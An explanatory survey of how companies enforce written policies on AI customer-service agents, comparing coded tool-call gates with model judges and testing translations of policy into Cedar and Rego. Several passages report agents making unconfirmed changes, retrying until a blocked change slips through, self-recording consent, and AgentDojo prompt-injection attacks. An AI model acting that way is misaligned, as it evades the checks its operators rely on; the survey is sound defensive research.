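An engineer can code a rule for one kind of unfair treatment, such as a promised spare part that never arrived, but can't list every complaint that the word "unfairly" covers. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that all general words have this problem to some degree. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it's unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled cases surrounded by a "penumbra" of cases that somebody has to decide. He later called this the "open texture" of rules. He also thought it was easy to exaggerate because, according to notes from Pomona College, he held that most laws apply clearly in most cases, which is why people can follow them.

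In the refund policy, "unfairly" clearly covers charging a customer twice, but it may or may not cover answering a complaint late and then apologizing. Even "refund" is ambiguous, because the policy doesn't specify whether $250 in store credit or a replacement grinder worth $250 counts as a refund above $200. An engineer who applies the limit only to the refund tool has decided that neither counts, perhaps without noticing.

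Hart's opponent Lon Fuller doubted that a rule's wording settles even the core cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked about a working army truck that local people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule against vehicles probably wasn't meant for it. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller used the example to insist that a rule's wording alone could never determine a legal outcome. The recalled heater is a similar case, because the 90-day limit plainly covers it but probably wasn't meant for it.

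If Fuller is right, code can only approximate any clause. A shop can accept that where the code rarely gives a different result from the clause, and it can check this by counting how often clerks want to override the 90-day rule.

### Three causes of a coverage gap

A coverage gap is the part of a written policy that a set of coded rules doesn't express. Vague wording can cause a gap. A gap can also occur when a condition is exact but depends on a fact that nobody records, such as a manager's approval of a refund by phone. Other facts may exist only in the conversation, as a customer's confirmation usually does.

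Each cause has its own remedy. If a word is vague, the policy's owner can replace it with a list of cases or leave it to someone's judgment. If a record is missing, the company needs a new field and somebody to fill it in, and until then a model judge has no more information than a policy engine. A model that reads the conversation has a clear advantage only when the needed fact is in the conversation.

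No check on tool calls, coded or not, can enforce a duty to act. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues point out in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025) that such a check never runs if the agent doesn't make a call the policy required. For example, the agent might never issue a refund that a customer is owed.

### Counting the requirements in an airline policy

In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) divided the airline policy from τ²-bench into 43 requirements. They found that software could check 14 of these, such as the limit of five passengers per booking, from the tool call alone. The other 29 require more than the call, so they conclude that guards that have access only to the call can't enforce most of the policy.

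That figure overstates how much of the policy depends on conversation. By the researchers' labels, 10 of the 29 depend only on recorded facts, such as whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. A policy engine with access to the booking database could check those. The remaining 19, or 44% of the policy, involve the dialogue in some way. They include getting an explicit "yes" before any change, asking whether the passenger wants insurance, and finding out why the passenger is cancelling. Some of the 19 still need no understanding of language. For example, one requires the agent to make only one tool call at a time, which software can enforce by counting calls.

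### Coded guards and a model verifier

Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard, their model judge, with ToolGuard, an IBM system designed by Zwerdling and colleagues. ToolGuard uses a language model to match each part of a policy to the tools it applies to, write examples of allowed and forbidden calls, and then write Python code that passes tests based on those examples. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a component that adds ToolGuard's checks to agents, so companies can already try it.

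The comparison used the 50 airline tasks, with four attempts at each. Every agent had the full policy in its prompt, and the verifier was always the same model as the agent. One version of the verifier read only the policy, and the other also had a checklist for each tool, which GPT 5.4 had written from the policy. The scores are pass^4, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all four attempts.

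| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | Verifier with policy | Verifier with policy and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

ToolGuard improved refusals for all three agents but hurt performance on the 26 tasks where the agent had to make a permitted change. Sonnet 4.6 completed 13 of those tasks on every attempt without a guard, but only 5 with ToolGuard. GPT 5.4 completed 5 either way. Since Sonnet 4.6 did much better than GPT 5.4 without a guard but only matched it with ToolGuard, the guards probably limited how many tasks an agent could complete.

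Sonnet's results with ToolGuard also barely varied between attempts. Its average success was 58.5% and its pass^4 was 58%, so nearly every task either always passed or always failed. Fixed rules that reject the same permitted changes every time would produce this pattern.

On the permitted-change tasks, ToolGuard blocked 203 of Sonnet's 258 attempted changes, and the verifier with the checklist blocked 93 of 255. Some of these blocks were correct, because an agent may attempt a permitted change too early or with the wrong details. The counts also include repeated attempts. Kang and colleagues report that ToolGuard's fixed error messages led agents to retry blindly, while the verifier's messages named the missing step, and the agent could usually correct it in one turn.

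The original test of ToolGuard, by Zwerdling and colleagues, couldn't have revealed this problem because the customer asks for something forbidden in all 22 of its airline tasks. Average success rose from 45% to 68.5%, but a guard that refused everything might also do well on those tasks.

It's also unclear how far the results apply to coded guards in general. The *PolicyGuard* paper says ToolGuard's code can't see the conversation. But Zwerdling and colleagues list the chat history among its inputs, partly so it can check consent, and Kang and colleagues say in their later *PolicyGuide* paper that ToolGuard can use it. The comparison therefore tests one set of generated guards, whose rules may contain errors, rather than the best guards that could be written in code.

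### Mistakes by the verifier

The verifier also blocked permitted changes, sometimes because it applied the policy more literally than a clerk would. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rejected a customer's "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because the reply wasn't just the word "yes". That task succeeded on all four attempts without a guard but on only one of four with the verifier. In another task, the verifier required the agent to offer insurance again, with its cost and benefits, to a passenger who had already declined it. Some of this strictness came from the checklist. The researchers compared it with the policy by hand and found that 5 of its 48 items required something the policy doesn't.

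The verifier also let through two calls that code would have caught. In one, it accepted the agent's claim that a gift card could cover a $192 fare difference, and the booking software then rejected the payment because the balance was too low. In the other, it accepted a flight that didn't exist on the requested date.

### Removing the conversation

To test whether the conversation mattered, Kang and colleagues hid the customer's and agent's messages from the verifier but still showed it the tool calls and their results. They used GPT 5.4 and the version without a checklist. Without the messages, the verifier approved no changes, so success on the permitted-change tasks fell from 26% to zero across 104 attempts. On the tasks that required a refusal, success rose from 95.8% to 99%.

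The result is not very surprising, since a checker that requires a confirmation will block everything if it can't see one. Reading the conversation wasn't enough to make the verifier useful on these tasks, either. GPT 5.4 succeeded on 43% of attempts with no guard, fewer with the verifier but no checklist, and 44% with the verifier and the checklist.

The researchers also give a mathematical version of the argument. Let $A$ be the proposed call and $p$ the chance that it complies, given both the call and everything that came before it. A guard that sees only $A$ estimates the chance of compliance, and its error is the average squared difference between that estimate and the truth, which is 1 if the call complies and 0 if it doesn't. The lowest error it can reach is

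$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(p \mid A)]$$

The left-hand term is the error that would remain even if the guard saw the whole history, and the right-hand term is the extra error from seeing only the call. Suppose the shop's agent proposes many identical $150 refunds, and customers have confirmed half of them. A guard that read the conversation perfectly would make no errors, so the left-hand term is zero. A guard that sees only the call can do no better than estimate a 0.5 chance that the customer confirmed, which gives an error of 0.25.

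This is a limit on information, and it applies equally to code and models. If trusted software adds a "confirmed" field to the call, the extra error disappears and one line of code can do the check.

### How strong the evidence is

The test had only 50 tasks, so the measured gains are imprecise. With GPT 5.4, the verifier with a checklist raised pass^4 by 12 points over no guard, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 24 points. With Gemini, the interval is 0 to 26 points. Sonnet's gain of 6 points amounts to three tasks, so the researchers ran four more attempts per task and found that average success rose by 4 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 7.5 points.

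Across the three agents, the verifier gained 20 tasks and lost 5 compared with no guard, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). But all three agents ran the same 50 tasks, so the results provide less evidence than 150 different tasks would. Most of the gain came from tasks that required a refusal, with 13 gained and none lost. On permitted changes, the verifier gained 7 and lost 5, which is no clear effect.

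The verifier clearly outperforms ToolGuard with Sonnet and Gemini. With GPT 5.4, its advantage is 6 points, with an interval from −4 to 16. Kang and colleagues also tested the verifier on the shop and phone-company tasks, but only with GPT 5.4. In each domain, it gained one task out of 114 compared with using no guard.

The verifier's extra work made each airline task 13 to 45 seconds longer on average, depending on the model.

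### Turning a confirmation into a record

A company that wants to keep clause (c) in code can change how customers confirm. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, describe a gate whose rules are in Lean, a language in which software can check mathematical proofs. In the refund shop, their method would work like this:

1. The agent proposes a refund, and the shop's software writes out the order, the amount and where the money will go.
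2. The customer sees these details on a screen that the agent doesn't control, and confirms them.
3. The software stores the confirmation, tied to those exact details and to the current state of the shop's records.
4. The gate allows a refund only if it matches an unused confirmation, which it then marks as used.

This handles the confirmation better than a judge does, as long as there is a screen. The experiments had none, so a language model read the conversation and decided what the customer would have confirmed. Some of its records were wrong, and the proofs don't cover that step. A shop that deals with customers by phone or email would have the same problem and would need something like the classifier that labels health data.

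Several of the airline's 19 dialogue requirements cover information that could also be recorded outside the conversation. A login can supply the user's identity, and a form can record the reason for a cancellation and whether the passenger wants insurance. A form can't enforce the policy's ban on subjective recommendations, because the ban concerns what the agent says. If a company turns enough of the conversation into forms, it may no longer need an agent.

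Sankar and colleagues coded only the parts of the three τ²-bench policies that a check on tool calls can enforce, which came to 45 rules. A model drafted the rules and people corrected them. With five Qwen models as agents, this check blocked 338 changes that the customer hadn't confirmed. When its refusals included a reason, overall success was 70.9%, compared with 72.7% without the check, a difference that could be due to chance.

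Success on the airline tasks rose slightly, from 68.8% to 71.2%, so coded rules don't necessarily lower success as ToolGuard did, although the agents were different. On the shop tasks, success fell from 73.9% to 66%. One shop rule was stricter than the written policy, which may have caused some of that drop.

### Guiding the agent through the steps

A gate can also act too late or not at all. The phone company's policy tells the agent to diagnose a fault, give the customer an instruction and then check whether it worked. If the agent changes no records during these steps, a gate on changes never runs. Kang and colleagues found that 54% of the requirements in that policy concern the order of steps, compared with about 5% for the airline and 4% for the shop.

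PolicyGuide instead has a model turn the policy into a graph of steps before the agent starts work. For the refund shop, the path might run from identifying the customer to looking up the order, checking the date, listing the details, getting a "yes" and issuing the refund. Each time the customer writes, a verifier model reads the conversation, follows the graph to the first incomplete step and gives the agent its next instruction. Ordinary code stores the current position, so the verifier doesn't have to work it out again from a long conversation.

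Unlike a gate, this approach fixes the order of the steps in advance and uses a model to decide whether each step has happened. The model must still interpret the customer's words to decide whether they confirmed, but the system runs that check at the right time.

With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, pass^4 on the phone tasks was 0.19 without a guard, 0.20 with PolicyGuard and 0.61 with PolicyGuide. On the airline tasks, PolicyGuide scored 0.62 and PolicyGuard scored 0.58. On the shop tasks, the three scores differed by at most two tasks.

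A smaller test on 40 phone tasks suggests that both the graph and the separate verifier matter. Putting the graph in the agent's prompt gave a pass^4 of 0.33, using a separate verifier with the plain policy gave 0.35, and combining the graph with a separate verifier gave 0.68.

PolicyGuide is weaker than a gate at stopping an agent that keeps trying. It removes the first unauthorized change after each customer message and explains the missing step, but if the agent immediately tries again, the change goes through. On the airline tasks that required a refusal, PolicyGuide scored 0.92 and PolicyGuard scored 1.0.

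### Who decides what to code

Someone has to decide which predicates to write as code and which to leave to a language-model judge. A person can do this in an afternoon for a shop whose policy has four clauses. A bank may have thousands of rules that regulators wrote, and having a language model sort them would be convenient.

In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether models can tell "decidable" predicates from those that need "judgment". A predicate was decidable if a fixed procedure could settle it from stated facts without interpretation. For example, software can check that a firm disclosed a conflict of interest within three business days, but whether the conflict was "material" takes judgment. Rhodes collected 832 predicates from six sources and asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, a version of Claude Sonnet and a version of Claude Opus to label each one.

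Rhodes measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of predicates on which two models agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

On easy cases, kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99. On 231 predicates from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates US brokers, it was between 0.20 and 0.50. The lowest figure comes from GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o called 41 of the predicates decidable and Llama called 145 decidable, with 39 on both lists. They also agreed that 84 needed judgment, so they agreed on 123 of the 231, or 53.2%. Chance alone would give 41.8%, so

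$$\kappa = \frac{0.532 - 0.418}{1 - 0.418} \approx 0.20$$

Nearly every predicate on GPT-4o's list was also on Llama's. The two models seem to rank predicates similarly by how easy they are to code, but they set very different cutoffs for what counts as codable.

Which model is more cautious depends on the text, so a company that picks a model for its caution on one text may find it less cautious on another. On the regulatory predicates, GPT-4o wrongly classified only 1% of the judgment cases as decidable. On 73 predicates from the rules of a working credit agent, it did so for 71%, while the other models ranged from 29% to 62%.

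Rhodes suggests that agent rules look mechanical because they name database fields. One rule forbids the agent from setting `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. Looking up that field would only confirm the agent's own account, because the agent writes the field itself.

Treating a rule that needs judgment as one that code can check is more dangerous than the reverse. Sending a simple rule to a language model wastes some money, but the company can see that expense. When code handles a rule that needs judgment, the company gets a definite "allow" on a question that nobody has considered.

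More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but didn't make them reliable. On predicates where the instructions produced a new consensus, it was right 58% of the time. When Rhodes replaced the worked examples in the instructions with other correct ones, the figure was 76%.

### The reference labels

These error rates depend on knowing the right answers, and for the regulatory text a language model supplied them. The kappa figures don't depend on those answers, because they compare the models only with each other. As a check, one person sorted 53 FINRA rules by hand. Kappa among the models was again low, at 0.34 to 0.48, but this time every model was too cautious, calling too few rules decidable.

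The labels for the credit agent came from how its developers graded each rule. Only 24 predicates counted as judgment cases, and 20 of those came from rules the developers checked with both code and a judge. If those 20 count as decidable, four judgment cases are left. The tendency to call agent rules codable is therefore plausible but rests on little data.

The four models are also old. Rhodes added a small reasoning model, which made the same mistake on 92% of the credit agent's judgment cases, but the study didn't include any model close to the best ones of late 2026.

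### Testing the check instead of the label

Rhodes's remedy, called COVER, treats the models' labels as suggestions and tests the code:

1. Several models label the predicate. Those that every model calls decidable go first.
2. A model writes a check, which consists of named facts to read from the record and a rule that combines them.
3. The software rejects the check if it just hands the whole question back to a model, for example through a single fact called `treated_unfairly`.
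4. It requires the facts to come from fields that the agent can't write.
5. It changes the facts one at a time, and rejects the check if the result never changes.
6. It rewords the records without changing their meaning, and rejects the check if the result changes too often.
7. A predicate whose check passes every test goes to code, and all others go to a judge.

In the refund shop, the 90-day clause should pass because the date comes from the courier, changing 30 days to 95 reverses the result, and rewording the record makes no difference. The goodwill clause would fail at step 3. The confirmation clause would fail at step 4 if the agent records the customer's answer, but could pass if a separate screen records it.

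An earlier version accepted a check if it gave the same answers as a model judge. That didn't work, because checks that matched the judge more closely were no more likely to be for decidable predicates. The judge could make the same mistakes as the models that had labelled the predicates.

COVER had only a slightly lower error rate than a simple vote on the credit agent's 73 predicates, and it saved about half as many calls to a judge. Accepting every predicate on which the four models agreed sent 41 to code, 7 of them wrongly (17%). COVER sent 20, 3 of them wrongly (15%). Rhodes had hoped for higher precision at a similar saving and reports that the method fell short. The test used 36 invented records, and a model still read the facts from them.

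Step 4 is probably the most useful part for a company, and a person can apply it without the other steps. None of the steps can show that a check covers everything its predicate requires. For example, one of the credit agent's obligations had three parts, but the code that passed the tests checked only one.

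## Whether translated code says what the policy says

Code that checks only one part of a three-part obligation still runs without errors and gives clear answers, so nobody has an obvious reason to look at it again. Language models now draft much of the code that enforces policy. They wrote the first versions of ToolGuard's checks, LeanGuard's 45 rules and the 16 airline rules that Zhang and colleagues tested. Drafting a rule now takes little time or effort, and it is harder to check whether the rule means the same as the policy clause.

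Most systems that translate policies follow roughly the same steps:

1. Software or a model splits the document into clauses and picks out the ones that limit what the agent may do.
2. A model turns each clause into a rule.
3. Software checks each rule against the tool definitions, for example to confirm that the arguments it reads exist.
4. Software runs the rules on test requests, or a solver proves something about them.
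5. A person reviews the result.

### Valid code with the wrong meaning

Current models rarely write invalid code. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave two models 375 access requirements, each with a list of the fields that rules could use, and one attempt to write each requirement as a Cedar policy. GPT-6 Astra's policies were valid 98% of the time and Claude Opus 5's every time, but only 34% of GPT-6 Astra's and 31% of Claude Opus 5's passed every check on what they had to allow and forbid. The policies passed just over 70% of the individual checks on average, so most of those that failed were still partly correct.

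One requirement lets finance managers pay invoices only during business hours. Each invoice also needs approval, unless the manager is on the company's network. A natural translation puts the network exception in a separate `permit` rule. This is valid Cedar, but it lets a manager on the network pay an unapproved invoice at midnight. Under the requirement, the exception waives only the approval, so the business-hours limit still applies.

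Rego drafts go wrong in similar ways. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes four errors that the compiler does not catch: a prohibition that no active rule enforces, a dropped condition such as "for their team", a rule that gives every nurse a permission the policy reserves for the assigned nurse, and a missing default, which leaves some requests without an answer.

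One study used Claude to compare a single prompt with a pipeline that first breaks each statement into parts, such as who may do what and under which conditions. Of the eight prohibitions that both methods translated, the pipeline wrote a working deny rule for seven and the single prompt for three. Eight cases are too few to support much of a conclusion. A missing deny rule is also less dangerous when the policy file denies actions by default, because the action stays blocked until somebody adds a broader rule that allows it.

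Part of the pipeline's advantage came from a simple software check that sends a draft back to the model if the policy text contains a phrase such as "their own records" but the code has no condition on ownership. With this check, all five ownership rules had the condition, compared with two of five from the single prompt. Unlike validation, the check compares the code with the policy's original wording, but only for phrases that somebody listed in advance.

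### A late refund with a manager's approval

AWS's tool for turning English into Cedar follows the common steps closely. AWS says the administrator's prompt has to include any custom claims from the login token, such as the shop's "support" role. Software builds a schema from the tool descriptions and checks the model's draft against it. Cedar's analysis then checks for logical faults such as impossible conditions. Errors at either stage go back to the model, which tries again.

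When the administrator attaches the rules to a gateway, AWS analyzes the whole set and rejects it if it finds a logical error such as a conflict. Each draft comes with the analysis findings, according to AWS's *PolicyGenerationAsset*. AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* recommends reviewing drafts before production and says administrators have seven days to use a draft before the service deletes it. AWS reports that the loop makes drafts significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

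Suppose the refund shop's manager types in the policy, and the model carries the exception in clause (a) over to clause (b):

```
// (b) No refund after 90 days
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when { context.input.daysSinceDelivery > 90 }
unless { context.input.managerApproved };
```

The written clause has no exception. With this rule, a manager who approves a $400 refund because of its size also waives the 90-day limit, perhaps without knowing the date. Here is how the usual checks would deal with the error:

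| Check | Catches the error? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Validation against the tool's arguments | No | Both fields exist |
| Analysis for rules that always or never apply | No | The rule applies to some requests and not others |
| Tests that a model writes from the rule | No | They expect an approved late refund to pass |
| Replay of last year's refunds | Sometimes | The records must include an approved late refund that somebody has marked as forbidden |
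| Solver with a separate statement of clause (b) | Yes | It finds a late refund that the rule allows |
| Person comparing the rule with the clause | Probably | They have to ask where the `unless` came from |

Validation would catch a different error, such as a reference to `daysSincePurchase` when the tool has no such argument. Analysis would catch a rule that required a delivery both more than 90 and fewer than 30 days ago. A general-purpose check could not detect the copied exception, because it looks like a rule a shop might well want.

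A solver needs something to compare the rule with. Let $P$ be the set of requests that the rules allow, $L$ the requests that they must allow, and $U$ the requests that they may allow. The translation is acceptable if

$$L \subseteq P \subseteq U$$

For clause (b), $U$ contains no refund after day 90. The draft allows an approved $120 refund on day 95, so that request is in $P$ but not in $U$, and the solver can return it as a counterexample. But somebody has to write $L$ and $U$, and if that person makes the same mistake as the draft and assumes that approval lifts both limits, $U$ contains the request and the proof succeeds.

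A company that doesn't want to write such sets could have a second model translate the policy independently and use Cedar's comparison to list requests on which the two drafts differ. The manager would then see the late refund and could decide. The comparison would miss any misreading that both models share.

### Fixing the meaning before writing the policy

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, settle the two sets before the policy exists. They call a policy that describes part of $L$ a floor and one that bounds $U$ a ceiling. The system works like this:

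1. A model proposes the vocabulary for the rules, a map of which requests each sentence restricts, and one short Cedar condition for each sentence.
2. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves or rejects each piece next to its source sentence.
3. Ordinary code combines the approved pieces into floors and ceilings and fixes them.
4. A model writes the policy, and the solver checks it.
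5. If a check fails, the model learns whether to tighten or loosen the policy, usually with an example request. It can't change the floors and ceilings.

In the refund shop, the map would have to record whether the 90-day limit applies to every refund or only to those without approval. The reviewer would then choose between these two readings, a choice that was left to chance when the model drafted the code.

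A mistake in the vocabulary is especially hard to find later. The paper's example is a musician who shares an album and lets band members download its tracks. If the vocabulary has only a general "band member" role, a member of any band can download the album. Every later check uses the same vocabulary, so none of them can detect the mistake. In its own run, the system avoided this by recording which band made each album and who belongs to each band.

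Vatsa and colleagues tested the system on 200 requirements for which they had separately built reference policies. The system's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases (89%). When GPT-6-Luna, the model the system uses, wrote the policy directly, it matched the reference in 132 cases (66%). The requirements were probably clearer than a real company manual, because an earlier model had written them from structured specifications.

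The system finished 197 policies, and the solver certified that each satisfied its own floors and ceilings. Nineteen still differed from the reference. The proofs were correct, so the error was in the approved statement of the policy. In 16 of the 19, the floor required access that the reference denies.

Plans from this system also served as the standard for the 375 requirements that GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 did so poorly on. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the solver can't establish that the plans are faithful, and they had human and model reviewers check only samples. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be reasonable readings that differ from the plan's.

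A second test used requirements documents for course registration, conference reviewing and medical records, and the system had to write its own vocabulary. It could express 270 of 316 requests and decided 268 of them correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided only 109 correctly. Most of direct generation's errors concerned medical records, where its broad actions and generic resources could describe nearly every request but lost the distinctions that the rules depended on. The evaluation doesn't yet cover human review, so it's unclear whether a tired manager approving dozens of small conditions would notice the important errors.

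Having a formal statement also improves the drafts. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, to write Cedar and then let it retry. Retrying raised its success rate by 2 points when it learned only that its policy had failed, but from 43% to 64% when it saw descriptions of the failed checks and example requests.

They also trained the small model on 1,024 cases from one invented organization with a fixed vocabulary. Its success on new combinations of that organization's rules rose from 8% to 95%. A large company that writes many similar rules might find this worthwhile. But the same pipeline produced both the training answers and the grading, so the model may have partly learned how that pipeline reads ambiguous sentences. A company would need to make sure its training cases contain the readings it wants.

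### Tests and critics that share a misreading

Few companies will write floors and ceilings for a refund policy, and they usually rely on tests instead. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a pipeline that extracts the parts of each policy statement and uses them to generate both Rego rules and tests. Of the 389 statements it accepted, 371 (95.3%) became code that compiled. Of those, 82.2% passed the tests for requests that should be allowed, and 98.9% passed the tests for requests that should be refused.

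The pass rate fell from 82.2% to 62.1% when fixed rules, rather than a model, wrote the tests. The researchers attribute most of the failures to faulty tests. They are probably right, but if the tests are unreliable, passing them doesn't establish much either. If the extraction step drops the words "with a manager's approval", the condition will be missing from both the code and the tests, so the code can pass despite the omission. The researchers plan to separate test writing from policy writing for this reason.

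Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's structured-decomposition pipeline uses the generated code to repair tests. If a rule contains a condition that the test request doesn't meet, software adds the missing value to the request so that it passes. A test repaired this way can't reveal that the code imposes a condition the policy doesn't. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge this limit and describe their measure of correctness as operational validity, not equivalence to the policy's intent. By that measure, the pipeline translated 50.3% of 372 statements and the single prompt translated 15.3%. The single prompt did worse mostly because it returned no code for 295 statements.

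A second model can instead compare the draft with the original text. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Gemini 3 Pro generates the code from the agent's instructions, its tool definitions and the policy documents. Two critics review each draft and send their objections back to the generator. One is ordinary software that checks for syntax errors, schema violations and contradictions. The other is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scores the draft's meaning against a rubric. The model critic can detect a dropped condition, which tests built from the same extraction can't. But both models come from one family, and Yang's results on overlapping errors suggest that they will sometimes misread a sentence the same way.

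The researchers at Sondera tried the method on an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. They replayed recorded runs through the resulting Cedar rules. In ordinary tasks, the agents tried to change a record in 259 runs, and the rules blocked 253 of those runs. The rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before any change.

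That result shows broader coverage than an earlier set of 23 hand-written rules, which is what the researchers wanted to measure. The benchmark has no safety policy of its own, so agents that never asked for confirmation may have been rightly blocked under the new one. But a broken rule that refused every change would have scored even higher, so the result doesn't show that the rules are usable. The researchers warn that overly narrow rules make an agent so unhelpful that developers switch the protection off.

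### The rule that blocked the login

Models do write rules that refuse everything. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often this happens and built a compiler to remove such rules. It has four passes:

1. **Parse.** Code splits the policy into clauses and records the section each came from.
2. **Extract.** A model, Gemma 4 26B, turns each clause into candidate rules of the form "block when", choosing the condition from a fixed list. It does this five times.
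3. **Resolve.** Code checks each candidate against the tool definitions and two tables, one of the tools that can satisfy each condition and one of the arguments it reads. It repairs or rejects faulty candidates, then keeps the rules that a majority of the five runs produced.
4. **Materialize.** Code writes out the surviving rules, each with its source sentence, and a report of every repair and rejection.

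People prepare the list of conditions, 34 for the three τ²-bench domains, and the code that evaluates each one. The model therefore has to match policy sentences to conditions and tools, which is easier than writing rules from scratch.

The shop policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation, by email or by name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that look customers up by those details. No conversation could have got past authentication. The third pass detects rules that block the tools needed to satisfy them, and it exempted the two lookup tools from this rule.

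Other candidates required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status, or required a login even though the airline's system has no login tool.

Only 10 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline survived, and 5 of the 53 for the shop. These figures understate the model's performance, because most of the discarded candidates (42 and 45) were duplicates from running the extraction five times. The third pass found faults in 29 airline and 7 shop candidates, and could repair some of them. Still, when Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on a separate batch of candidates, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, and one of its rules would have refused every call to every airline tool.

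### Faults that the structure doesn't show

These checks need neither a solver nor a statement of what the policy intends, because a rule that blocks its own precondition is wrong under any interpretation of the policy. They can't detect a rule that works but means something different from the policy.

The phone company's policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that did the opposite, forbidding payment requests while a bill is overdue. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that ended successfully.

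Replay works well for a fault that large, but it didn't flag a subtler one in the airline rules. The policy includes the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and the compiled rule blocks every call to the tool that changes a reservation's flights. But another part of the policy allows cabin changes even for basic economy, and these are made with the same tool, so the rule blocked legitimate upgrades.

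The researchers had also written 16 airline rules by hand, to measure violations independently. Their version of this rule has the same fault, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it. They found the fault when a model judge disagreed with some of the gate's refusals and they went back to the records. A person comparing the policy sentence with the rule would probably have missed it.

The gate nonetheless prevented most violations. With Gemma 4 26B as the agent, the share of record-changing calls that broke a clause in the hand-written rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the shop tasks. Counting violations with the hand-written rules gives better evidence than counting them with the gate's own rules would. The airline agent also made only 116 changes, down from 353, because the gate refused so many. Its chance of succeeding four times in a row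 rose from 21% to 34%, while success on the shop tasks didn't clearly change.

The agent's violation rates before the gate was added depend on whether one "yes" can cover several changes. The hand-written rules require a fresh confirmation for every change. If a customer can instead confirm several announced changes at once, the gate lowered the rates from 36.8% to 2.6% and from 13.6% to 5.3%. The policy's wording favors the stricter reading but doesn't quite settle the question.

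Two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule accounted for 21 of the 40 remaining shop violations. The compiler found candidate rules in only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the shop policy.

### Legitimate tasks that the gate refused

Yu and colleagues also ran the gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark where text is planted to redirect the agent. It has no written policies, so they wrote a page of policy for each of its four settings and compiled it. The central rule in each lets the agent send things only to people, accounts or addresses that the user has named, although the banking version also allows past payees.

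| Setting | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, with gate | Attacks that succeeded, no gate | Attacks that succeeded, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% | 46.5% | 0.0% |
| Office work | 87.5% | 65.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| Slack messaging | 90.5% | 14.3% | 70.5% | 0.0% |

The travel and banking losses could be chance, since each was measured on 20 tasks or fewer. The Slack loss is very large. A Slack user might ask the agent to summarize an article that a colleague posted and send it to the team. The user never typed the article's address, so the rule treats it like an address that an attacker planted.

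An earlier compilation for Slack let the agent do more work because its rule was faulty. The rule read an argument named `recipient`, which most of the messaging tools don't have, so it never fired on those tools. The agent completed 57.1% of ordinary tasks, and 14.3% of attacks succeeded. Once the compiler had repaired the rule, no attacks succeeded, but the agent could no longer do most of the work. The repaired rule is somewhat stricter than the written clause, but much of the lost work is due to the policy itself, so a faithful translation can show a company that it doesn't want to enforce the policy it wrote.

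### What a model judge adds to each conversation

Yu and colleagues rebuilt a judge like PolicyGuard, which reads the conversation before every change, and ran it on the airline tasks. The agent succeeded on 47.2% of attempts with the judge and 47.6% with the coded gate, a difference well within the noise. The judge required 347 model calls over 250 conversations and made the average conversation 74% longer, at 37.1 seconds instead of 21.3. The gate took about three microseconds per tool call.

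Sixteen extra seconds may not bother a customer who is typing replies, and Kang and colleagues measured similar delays. The choice of model matters more. When Yu and colleagues used a local model as the judge, the agent succeeded five times in a row on 16% of tasks, compared with 32% for the gate. That difference matters to a company that can't send customers' conversations to an outside provider. The compiler also uses a model, but only when the policy changes. Compiling the airline rules took 40 model calls, which cost about a dollar with the commercial model and nothing in fees with the local one.

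### Judgment at drafting time

A sceptic could object that translation only moves the model's judgment to an earlier point, where fewer people are watching. The model that translated the basic-economy sentence made one wrong decision, and the gate then applied it to every passenger who wanted an upgrade. A judge reading the whole policy for each request might have got most of those requests right.

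The usual reply is that a person can review drafted code once, but nobody can review every verdict from a language-model judge before it takes effect. The airline gate has ten rules, each printed with its source sentence, and a manager could read them all quickly. The judge made 347 decisions in the same test.

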